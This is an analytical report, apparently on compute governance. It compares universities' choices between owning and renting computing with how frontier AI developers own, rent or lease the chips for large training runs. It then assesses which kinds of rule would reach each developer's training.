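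This is one small, atypical group. Its university is in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, and research-computing staff there could put Lillian in touch with an Amazon developer. Still, the case suggests that groups don't always pay for the cloud because they prefer it. If the cluster's funding had lasted longer, the group might well have stayed on it.

### Why cost comes last in one survey and first in others

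Later surveys seem to disagree about how much cost matters. The Cloud Forum (2026), a yearly meeting for university cloud staff with links to the network consortium Internet2, collected 50 responses from 49 institutions. Of ten motives for using the cloud, greater agility ranked first, better support for research eighth, and "reduce costs" last. Researchers in Canada, by contrast, told the Alliance Researcher Council that cost and ease of use mattered most, and researchers in Australia told the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) the same.

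| Survey | Who answered | What they were explaining | Place of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASC 2021, as reported by Snapp-Childs and colleagues | Mostly university computing centres | Why the institution buys commercial cloud for research | 10 of 69 rent to save money in some cases |
| Cloud Forum | 49 institutions | Why the institution uses the cloud, and what gets in the way | Saving money is the last of 10 motives; cost is the first of 11 obstacles |
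| Alliance Researcher Council | Canadian researchers | Which cloud service they choose | In the top two, with ease of use |
| ARDC | Australian researchers | Which cloud platform they choose | In the top two, with ease of use |

These answers are consistent because they respond to different questions. Institutions don't expect the cloud to save them money, and they see its cost as the biggest obstacle to using it. Researchers who already use a cloud choose one that is cheap and easy to use. The Canadian and Australian results concern the choice between cloud services, some of them publicly funded, so they can't show whether anyone would prefer a cluster. They do suggest that cloud users care about price.

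The Cloud Forum survey also covers far more than research. A university may use the cloud for its website, payroll and backups, and "agility" could refer to any of these uses. The organisers acknowledge that several respondents wanted more questions about HPC.

### Researchers and their universities face different prices

The University of Washington's cosmologists could use Amazon without a decision from the central administration. Rob Fatland, the university's research computing director, told EdTech Magazine (2024) that "Everybody gets to choose their own path". He thought this freedom was good for faculty but that some would choose less efficient methods. In Canada, the Alliance Researcher Council (2023) described commercial cloud use as ad hoc, with either an institution or an individual researcher's grant paying for it.

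Researchers choosing between a campus cluster and the cloud are usually weighing time against money, not the two costs that the Indiana group compared. They can wait for the cluster, which is often free to them, or pay for the cloud and start with little or no delay. A doctoral student with a deadline may sensibly spend $500 of grant money to avoid two days in a queue, even though the university could have supplied the same computing for less.

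The hidden costs of a cluster can also make the cloud seem even more expensive by comparison than it is. *Experiences of Commercial Supercomputing in Radio Astronomy Data Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people in Australian radio astronomy. Five of them observed that public supercomputers look free to their users, while a commercial provider's charges are explicit. One said that academics tend to compare "just hardware cost with cost of everything", because their institutions had always supplied the power, labour and space. Some of the 23 institutions that rejected cloud HPC in the 2020 survey may have made that mistake, although most computing directors presumably know what their staff and electricity cost.

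Grants also distort the choice. In their review of earlier work, Sutherland and colleagues note that multi-year grants and university overheads favour buying hardware over paying a monthly bill, partly because American universities commonly add overhead charges to services bought with a grant but not to large equipment. Free credits from cloud companies favour the cloud instead. Harvard estimated that its researchers might have used over $1 million in credits in 2020, in addition to the well over $1 million the university spent on research in the cloud.

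A researcher can save money by renting cloud computing even when the university as a whole loses money. *A Review of Cloud Computing in Seismology* (2025) lists among the cloud's cost advantages that a laboratory doesn't have to buy equipment or employ someone full-time to maintain it. These are real savings for a laboratory with no cluster to use, but mostly not for a university that has already paid for a cluster and its staff.

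### Many users, but a small share of the computing

Surveys of cloud use can make the cloud look dominant. In the Cloud Forum survey, 98 per cent of institutions had some presence on Amazon's cloud and 94 per cent on Microsoft's. The ARDC counted over 170 respondents to its survey, more than half of whom used a commercial provider. CfA's *2022 Cloud Mini Survey Summary* (2022) reports that about 40 per cent of respondents at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts used cloud computing, and twice as many were interested in it.

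These figures are shares of users, so a scientist who keeps one backup on Amazon counts as much as one who runs a million core-hours there. Some surveys also include non-commercial clouds. In *Cloud Adoption Survey in Major Facilities and Mid Scale Institutes*, Berriman, Flynn and colleagues (2025) asked staff at large NSF-funded facilities about both academic and commercial clouds. Those facilities handle petabytes of data, so one could use a lot of cloud storage but do most of its computing elsewhere.

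Spending is a better guide to the amount of computing. In the 2020 survey, only one of the 53 institutions reported spending more than 10 per cent of its research-computing budget on cloud processing, and three reported spending more than that on cloud storage. About 30 per cent did not know. The survey had no option for zero, so some of the 38 institutions that reported spending 0 to 10 per cent on cloud processing may have bought none.

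The cloud's share of spending also overstates its share of computing if the cloud costs more. If its price per core-hour is three times as high, a university that spends 10 per cent of its computing money on the cloud gets less than 4 per cent of its core-hours there.

If Harvard's researchers used $2 million of cloud services in 2020, including credits, and spent all of it on processing at the Amazon prices that the Indiana group used, they got between 34 and 51 million core-hours. Indiana's Big Red II delivered about 140 million core-hours a year. The Open Science Grid, which pools computers at universities and laboratories, was supplying more than 170 million a month by March 2021, according to Sill. It sent some work to commercial clouds for specific reasons, such as access to GPUs.

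That exception matters for AI, and the CASC figures are weakest there. They predate the rush for AI chips and measure computing centres' size in ordinary processor cores, so a university that runs 95 per cent of its core-hours on campus could still rent most of its GPUs. In the 2026 Cloud Forum results, the proportion of institutions with generative AI in production rose from 32 to 54 per cent, which may be a sign of change. But a university that has only set up a staff chatbot could count towards that figure as much as one that trains its own models.

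## Does what universities do predict where the largest models are trained?

Universities are a poor guide to where the largest models are trained. Premise 2 holds that developers choose between owning and renting as research institutions do. But most universities with computing centres do the bulk of their work on their own machines, so developers who copied them would own their chips. A weaker version of the premise could hold if developers shared some researchers' reasons for paying extra to rent. They share a few, but because their training runs are so much larger, some of the same considerations favour owning.

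### How long a university would need

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that large runs reach 40 per cent of peak speed on average. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. A university with a cluster of 500 would need about 16 years.

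Renting chips doesn't make the largest training runs affordable for universities. Specialist GPU clouds charge $2 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so 69 million chip-hours would cost between $140 million and $240 million. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million to $24 million, which is more than Indiana University spent on Big Red II in four and a half years. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics.

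The same arithmetic gives rough times for larger machines:

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster | 500 | 19 months | 16 years |
| Horizon, University of Texas | about 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | about 44,000 | 7 days | 66 days |
| Colossus, xAI (March 2025) | 200,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |
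| Stargate Abilene (November 2026) | 1.02 million | 7 hours | 3 days |

These times hold only if one user has the whole machine and the chips still reach 40 per cent of peak speed when a million of them work together, so real runs would take longer.

The figure for Horizon is the least certain. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Horizon Opens to Early Users* that it has 4,000 Nvidia chips and can perform 20 × 10^18 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That speed probably assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chips can skip. Large training runs rarely allow this, so the table uses half the advertised speed. At the full advertised speed, 10^26 FLOP would take a little under five months.

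### How large academic machines are

Horizon is far larger than a typical campus machine. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes university clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand servers. It puts the peak speed of even the most powerful university-owned clusters at 0.1 to 10 petaflops, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.

American universities used to be much better represented on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, which included 100 of them in 2009. Snapp-Childs and colleagues counted only 15 systems on the November 2024 list that an American university or college had paid for and owned. The machine in 500th place cost about $5 million to buy, not counting installation, power or staff. Their count leaves out machines that universities run with federal money, so comparing the two numbers may overstate the decline.

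In June 2026 the highest-ranked machine operated by an American university was VISION, at Texas A&M (2026). It came 66th with 34.85 petaflops, and the next one was 24 places lower. Horizon overtook it in November, entering the list at number 24 with 132 petaflops. But Horizon is a national facility and, according to an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency's biggest-ever investment in computing infrastructure. It is therefore evidence of what the federal government will buy for researchers across the country, but little evidence of what a university would choose with its own money. The British government has gone further by funding Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which was 13th in the June list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

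The Top500 is an imperfect guide because owners choose whether to take part. The supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois doesn't submit its machines (The Next Platform, 2025), so the list misses some academic computing. It misses much more of the companies' computing because, as Pilz and colleagues explain, cloud providers have little to gain from interrupting paid work to run the ranking's benchmark test.

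The test also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers mostly don't. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores on it, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in the 8-bit arithmetic that some AI work uses. The list may also be becoming less informative. The November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

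Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers to get around these problems. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the combined performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and machines in mixed ownership made up the rest. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. However, governments are more open about their machines than companies are, which suggests the companies' true share is higher.

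The gap has probably widened since then. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, the largest company machine. By November 2026, it had about 4 per cent of Abilene's performance.

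A university can rent a company's machine, so who owns a machine doesn't determine who uses it. But academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models also fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023, according to a study by Besiroglu and others that Pilz and colleagues cite.

### Which reasons for renting carry over?

Much of the evidence on developers' reasons comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It had committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Because the company is trying to sell shares and also has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, the prospectus is not a neutral account, and the signed contracts are better evidence than the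 explanations.

#### Speed and scarce chips

Developers, like doctoral students facing a queue, will pay extra to avoid waiting. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the $2.35 for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

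The premium could still be worth paying. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, about two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute. Extra compute may earn less than this average, but a delay clearly costs money. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* gives this as the reason Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish data centres sooner. Universities' income rarely rises with their computing, so they can justify only a much smaller premium.

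Renting saves time only if someone already has working machines to spare. Some of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for starts between 2028 and 2031, so Anthropic will have to wait for it as an owner would. The demand for speed therefore favours companies that already have chips and power, whether they use the chips themselves or rent them out.

Universities face the same shortage with much less buying power. CASC's *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* reports that even the largest research universities struggle to obtain GPUs, and recommends that institutions in a region buy and run machines together. Large developers can instead sign contracts worth billions of dollars, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a roughly 30 per cent rise in GPU rental prices in 2026.

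#### Capital

The need for capital leads universities to buy computing hardware and independent developers to rent it. A university can buy a modest cluster for a few million dollars, and research grants often favour buying. For a developer, buying would take far more money than it has. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* puts the cost of one 1.35-gigawatt campus in West Virginia at $71 billion, including $47 billion for processors. That is about six times Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

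Anthropic can leave most of that spending to others by renting. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier told an interviewer, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

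Lenders and investors put up the money because Anthropic promises to pay rent for years. In one arrangement that Epoch AI describes, they provide roughly $35 billion to buy systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to support much of that debt under certain conditions if Anthropic stops paying. In another, the Australian firm Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and the Singaporean state investor GIC will own a company that builds data centres and leases them to Anthropic. A university can't raise money in a comparable way because it doesn't sell its computing and so has no income from it to promise to a lender.

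Lack of capital explains why some developers rent, but not all developers are short of it. Google and Meta can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, so the same $71 billion is much less of an obstacle to them.

#### Power

CASC lists power, cooling, space and staff among the limits on campus computing, so a university may rent because its machine room is full. Developers also run short of power, but they need much more of it. Horizon's new data centre has 20 megawatts, and the West Virginia campus will have almost 70 times as much. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on further growth. If the trends they measured continue, the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

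A shortage of power gives developers a reason to rent a site that someone else has connected to the grid, but they could still install their own chips there, as universities do when they use colocation. The shortage therefore makes landlords and energy suppliers important, but it doesn't determine who owns the chips.

#### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, have invested in it, buy its products and compete with it. A cloud provider that has invested in a developer has two reasons to want it as a customer, and the developer may get money and chips from the same company. The closest academic equivalent is the free credit that persuaded the University of Washington's cosmologists to try Amazon. But credits run out and don't give Amazon a stake in the cosmologists' results.

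These ties also give a developer a reason to leave. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put their own computing needs first and could learn things about its business that help them compete. It has built software that distributes work among different chips and clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

Autonomy, one of the reasons universities gave CASC for renting, is therefore a reason against renting for a developer. The cosmologists gained freedom by moving to Amazon because they no longer shared a cluster with other laboratories. Anthropic's suppliers also serve their own AI teams, so Anthropic would gain freedom by depending less on those suppliers.

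#### Constant use

The academic cost studies apply to developers best on the question of how busy a machine must be. Owning an H100 costs about $1.80 an hour on the lower of the two estimates from published prices. Against a one-year contract at $2.35, owning is cheaper for anyone who keeps the chip busy more than about 77 per cent of the time. (The 40 per cent in the worked example is a different measure: how fast a chip works while it is busy.)

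Large developers should be able to keep their chips that busy. When a month-long training run ends, a developer can use the chips for experiments, for the next model or for answering users, so it has less reason to rent than a university with a similar burst of work. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, so companies were not building them for one run at a time.

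Anthropic seems to be acting on this by moving part of its computing to what it calls Anthropic Direct, which it expects to bring "long-term economic advantages" and make up a growing share of its compute. It will not own everything there, though. Partners will find the land and power, run the buildings and lease the computing to Anthropic, for $125.2 billion over five years. The academic cost studies don't cover data centres owned by investors and used entirely by one tenant.

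Universities' other reasons for choosing where to compute have little relevance to the largest developers. These companies don't rent an unusual machine for one month a year, and they can afford staff that a small college cannot. Regulated health data, which may explain where a hospital's researchers run their computations, doesn't explain where a company trains a general-purpose model.

### What the academic evidence can still support

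The university studies support the claim that owning chips is cheaper for steady, heavy users and renting is cheaper for occasional ones. If cost were all that mattered, the largest developers would own their chips. Google and Meta mostly do, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. They rent because capital and speed matter more to them than the hourly cost, at least for now. Evidence about who holds the chips has to come from the developers' own contracts and data centres, not from surveys of universities.

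The academic evidence is a better guide to what small and medium-sized users do. CASC warns that training even a moderately sized model can occupy all of a university's GPUs for weeks, which is a good reason to rent for that one job. Start-ups and small laboratories must also weigh the costs of idle machines and staff. But they have no free campus cluster and no grant rules that favour buying equipment, so they probably rent more often than universities.

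Universities make up a tiny part of the market. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs Horizon, has nearly 5,500 GPUs, the largest concentration of computing power at any American university. Those GPUs provide about 0.05 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. A rule that missed every university could still cover almost all AI compute.

Training thresholds of 10^26 FLOP would not cover university training runs. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also out of reach for a campus cluster, which would need 19 months to reach it. Horizon could reach it in about a month, but only if its operators turned away every other user. The AI Act exempts models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

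With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, however, a university's choice between its own machines and the cloud would affect which of its projects a rule on cloud providers reached. A university with 500 H100s could cross that threshold in six days, or rent the same computing for about $140,000 to $240,000. The revoked Executive Order 14110 used this threshold for biological models, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use it as one sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties than "systemic risk".

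## Who owns and who rents the chips used for the largest training runs?

Companies that sell cloud services own most of the world's AI chips, but some of the largest developers train on their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google and xAI mostly train on chips they own, and Meta both owns and rents. If "cloud provider" means an outside company that rents out its machines, premise 3 (that cloud providers hold the compute for large training runs) clearly holds only for OpenAI and Anthropic among the five developers with the most compute. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips in a way that is neither ordinary cloud rental nor use of its own chips.

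### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent.

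These companies don't publish full counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers mostly from financial data. It uses each supplier's revenue and typical chip prices to estimate how many chips the supplier sold, then divides those chips among buyers. Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, and Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI compares financial analysts' estimates of how much each customer buys with that customer's capital spending.

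Checking a company's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue against its capital spending sometimes changes the estimate. Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, according to analysts' figures. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 per cent.

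Other chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. It converts each type to H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. It runs the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and reports the median, along with a range that excludes the highest and lowest 5 per cent of results. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

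In-house chips are the main reason the five companies' share of compute is much higher than their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was a little over 55 per cent in 2025. The 71 per cent figure also depends on how TPUs are counted. They provided about a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI credits every one of them to Google. It plans to revisit this assumption because Broadcom, which supplies the chips, was preparing to sell them to other customers.

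### How reliable and how current are the shares?

Differences of a few percentage points in these estimates mean little. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent. The estimates also count a chip when its supplier books the revenue, which can be months before the chip is working in a data centre.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 chips would be only 0.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

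Owners other than the five hyperscalers and Chinese companies hold about a quarter of the world's compute. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners in this group are probably "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The group also includes xAI, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy chips for their own use. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. If it had as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's suppliers, it would have had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the world total.

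All these shares are quickly becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which means suppliers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, suppliers would sell another 33 million in 2026, and compute sold before 2026 would make up less than 40 per cent of the total.

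Later figures cover new purchases rather than the whole stock of chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent, of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. Their share was "slightly over 50%" in the quarter that ended in January, so it is not obviously falling.

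TPUs could change who owns the chips more, since Google is no longer their only owner. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is half as much as Google's entire TPU stock at the end of 2025.

### Why 71 per cent is not the coverage of a rule on cloud rental

The phrase "in the cloud" can mean that a company that sells cloud services owns the chip, that an independent customer rents it, or that the cloud company's own AI laboratory uses it. A TPU in one of Google's data centres counts towards the 71 per cent whatever Google does with it. A rule on cloud rental applies if Google rents the TPU to Anthropic, but not if Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trains its Gemini models on it, because that is self-supply.

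A large part of the hyperscalers' 71 per cent is not for rent. Meta, which has no cloud division, accounts for roughly 10 percentage points. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, so the other half accounts for another 12 points or so. Subtracting both leaves a little under 50 per cent of the world's compute. Even that overstates how much the hyperscalers rent out, because Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI laboratories and products, and Google Cloud runs Gemini for paying customers. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear whether hyperscalers use more of their compute for rental, their laboratories or their other products.

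On the other hand, the 71 per cent excludes CoreWeave and the other neoclouds, whose business is renting out compute. The rented share of all AI compute could therefore be above or below 50 per cent.

Even if we knew exactly what share of AI chips is rented, we could infer little about who owns the chips used for the largest training runs, because each run uses only a small part of the world's compute. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have done this computation in 22 hours. At the same efficiency, an owner with 1 per cent of the world's compute could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. A rule that covered 95 per cent of AI chips could therefore still miss the largest run of the year.

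### OpenAI

OpenAI is the easiest developer to measure because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and gets a broadly similar result from OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing that year.

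Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supplied most of the computing power OpenAI rented, and OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. A rule covering rented chips would have applied to nearly all of OpenAI's training up to the end of 2025.

However, the company that rents chips to a customer doesn't always own them. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. A rule on rental would have to specify which company must check the customer and keep the records. If both must, they may count the same training run twice, and the run will go uncounted if each company leaves the job to the other.

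A rule on chip rentals could also fail to cover some of OpenAI's training if OpenAI installs its own chips at the 10-gigawatt campus it is leasing from SoftBank's company.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has also done most of its training on rented chips. It calls Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider" in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents in total. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, so no single provider hosts all of its training.

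Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to its amended IPO filing of 2 November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These minimum payments make up 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to compute and infrastructure. This total is much higher than those in the first press reports, partly because reporters counted different kinds of contract.

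Smaller cloud companies and a competitor supply some of the remaining chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic will pay Nscale $45 billion over six years to rent computing capacity in West Virginia. Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals to use Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX, which also owns xAI, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A rule limited to the largest cloud companies would not cover Nscale or SpaceX.

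#### Leased chips

By August 2026 Anthropic had arranged to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Early that year Epoch AI had expected it to buy TPUs in large numbers. According to Epoch AI, a company created for the lease deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's 2025 data centres, a gigawatt is about 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much computing power as all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure is probably higher.

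Different companies own the data centres that will house these chips. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents them and supplies Anthropic with space and operating services. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood thinks, but is not sure, that Fluidstack also installs and runs the chips. If it does, the chip owner, the building owner, the operator and the user are four separate parties.

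This arrangement is neither commercial cloud nor self-supply, because no company both owns and operates the machines it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't own them. A rule on whoever owns rented chips would apply to AI XPV Platform, which exists to hold chips and debt and may have no staff in the data centre. A rule on whoever operates the chips for a customer would probably apply to Fluidstack. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a rule for companies that sell "cloud services" applied to neither company.

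The wording would affect a lot of compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's planned cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and its total commitments at up to $750 billion once chip leases are included. By those figures, leases could account for more than a third of the total. The first data centre of this kind already opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which cites the prospectus.

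### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind trains on its parent company's chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that it uses slightly under half of Google's compute, or just under 2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A reporting rule worded to cover only rental customers would therefore require Google to report Anthropic's large training runs but not Gemini's.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Many of them run the systems that select posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram, and outside estimates from mid-2025 put the share used for Meta's most advanced AI work at about half. Meta has also rented chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. It is not publicly known which of its training runs use rented chips. A rule that applies only to rented chips could therefore miss Meta's largest training run, and Meta could avoid the rule by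 using its own chips.

xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites in Memphis at the end of 2025, and perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 more elsewhere. It trained Grok 4 at Colossus on its own chips, so a rule on cloud rental would have missed the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres, but this doesn't make xAI a cloud customer in the ordinary sense.

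When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in 2026, the site came within the scope of a rental rule without the chips moving. xAI still has Colossus 2 for its own work and was planning to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Meta may also lease data center capacity to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes reported talks between them in July.

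Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, presumably mostly on their own chips. Their labs appear less advanced than Google's and Meta's and probably use much less compute, but Epoch AI has little information about either lab.

### How much of the leading developers' compute would a rental rule reach?

The share of their compute that the five leading developers rent is a better measure than the 71 per cent. For Google and Meta, the table includes only the compute that their most advanced AI laboratories use.

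| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Who owned most of them | What is known about training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | About half of compute went to inference in 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google | Under a third of compute spending went on serving customers in the first half of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Google | Unknown |
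| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps 1.1 million | Meta | Unknown |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | xAI | Unknown |

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2.7 million of the roughly 6.3 million H100-equivalents in the table. A rule on renting chips would therefore have applied to a little over 40 per cent of the five developers' compute. This figure is rough because Anthropic's total is a minimum and the totals for Google and Meta are partly guesses.

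The rental share has probably changed since then. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 alone would have added about 5 percentage points. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, so both developers that rent are expanding very fast. But Anthropic's leased chips count towards the rental share only if the rule covers them, and any chips OpenAI buys for itself would lower the share.

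The table also combines training with other uses. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. That includes experiments as well as the final training of new models, and none of the five developers has published a figure for final training alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also covers research, development and inference together. A rental rule would reach well over 40 per cent of the training if Google uses most of DeepMind's compute to answer users while OpenAI and Anthropic use most of theirs for training, and less if the opposite is true.

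It is even harder to say where the largest runs of 2026 took place, because Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

### Which developers would each rule reach?

The table compares four kinds of rule, assuming that the United States writes the rule and can enforce it against American companies. "Yes" means that the rule would apply to some company that supplies or uses the developer's training compute, whether or not that company could see or stop the training.

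| Whose training | (a) Rental to independent customers | (b) Every operator of a large cluster, including self-supply | (c) Chip sales | (d) Data-centre sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for nearly all its compute at the end of 2025 | Yes | Yes, when its cloud providers buy chips | Yes |
| Anthropic, on cloud contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes for Nvidia chips; TPUs and Trainium depend on the wording | Yes |
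| Anthropic, on leased chips | Depends on the wording | Yes, probably through Fluidstack | Yes, when the leasing company buys them | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes for Nvidia chips; TPUs depend on the wording | Yes |
| Meta | Only on chips it rents | Yes | Yes for Nvidia and AMD chips | Yes |
| xAI | No, on its own chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's own laboratories | No, except on chips they rent from others | Yes | Yes for Nvidia chips; in-house chips depend on the wording | Yes |
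| Chinese developers | Only on chips rented from companies under US law | Only on clusters under US law | Yes for American chips sold legally; no for Huawei's | Only at sites under US law |

The wording of a rule on chip sales matters for in-house chips because they are not sold the way Nvidia sells H100s. Google designs the TPU and Broadcom supplies it, so the rule would apply to Google's own TPUs only if it covered chips that a company orders for itself. Amazon's Trainium raises the same problem.

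A rule covering every operator of a large cluster fills most of the gaps in the rental column, but only if the size threshold is low enough. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a developer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 3,200 to reach 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3,200 would cover many more operators. A developer that trains for longer or combines several sites could use clusters below either size.

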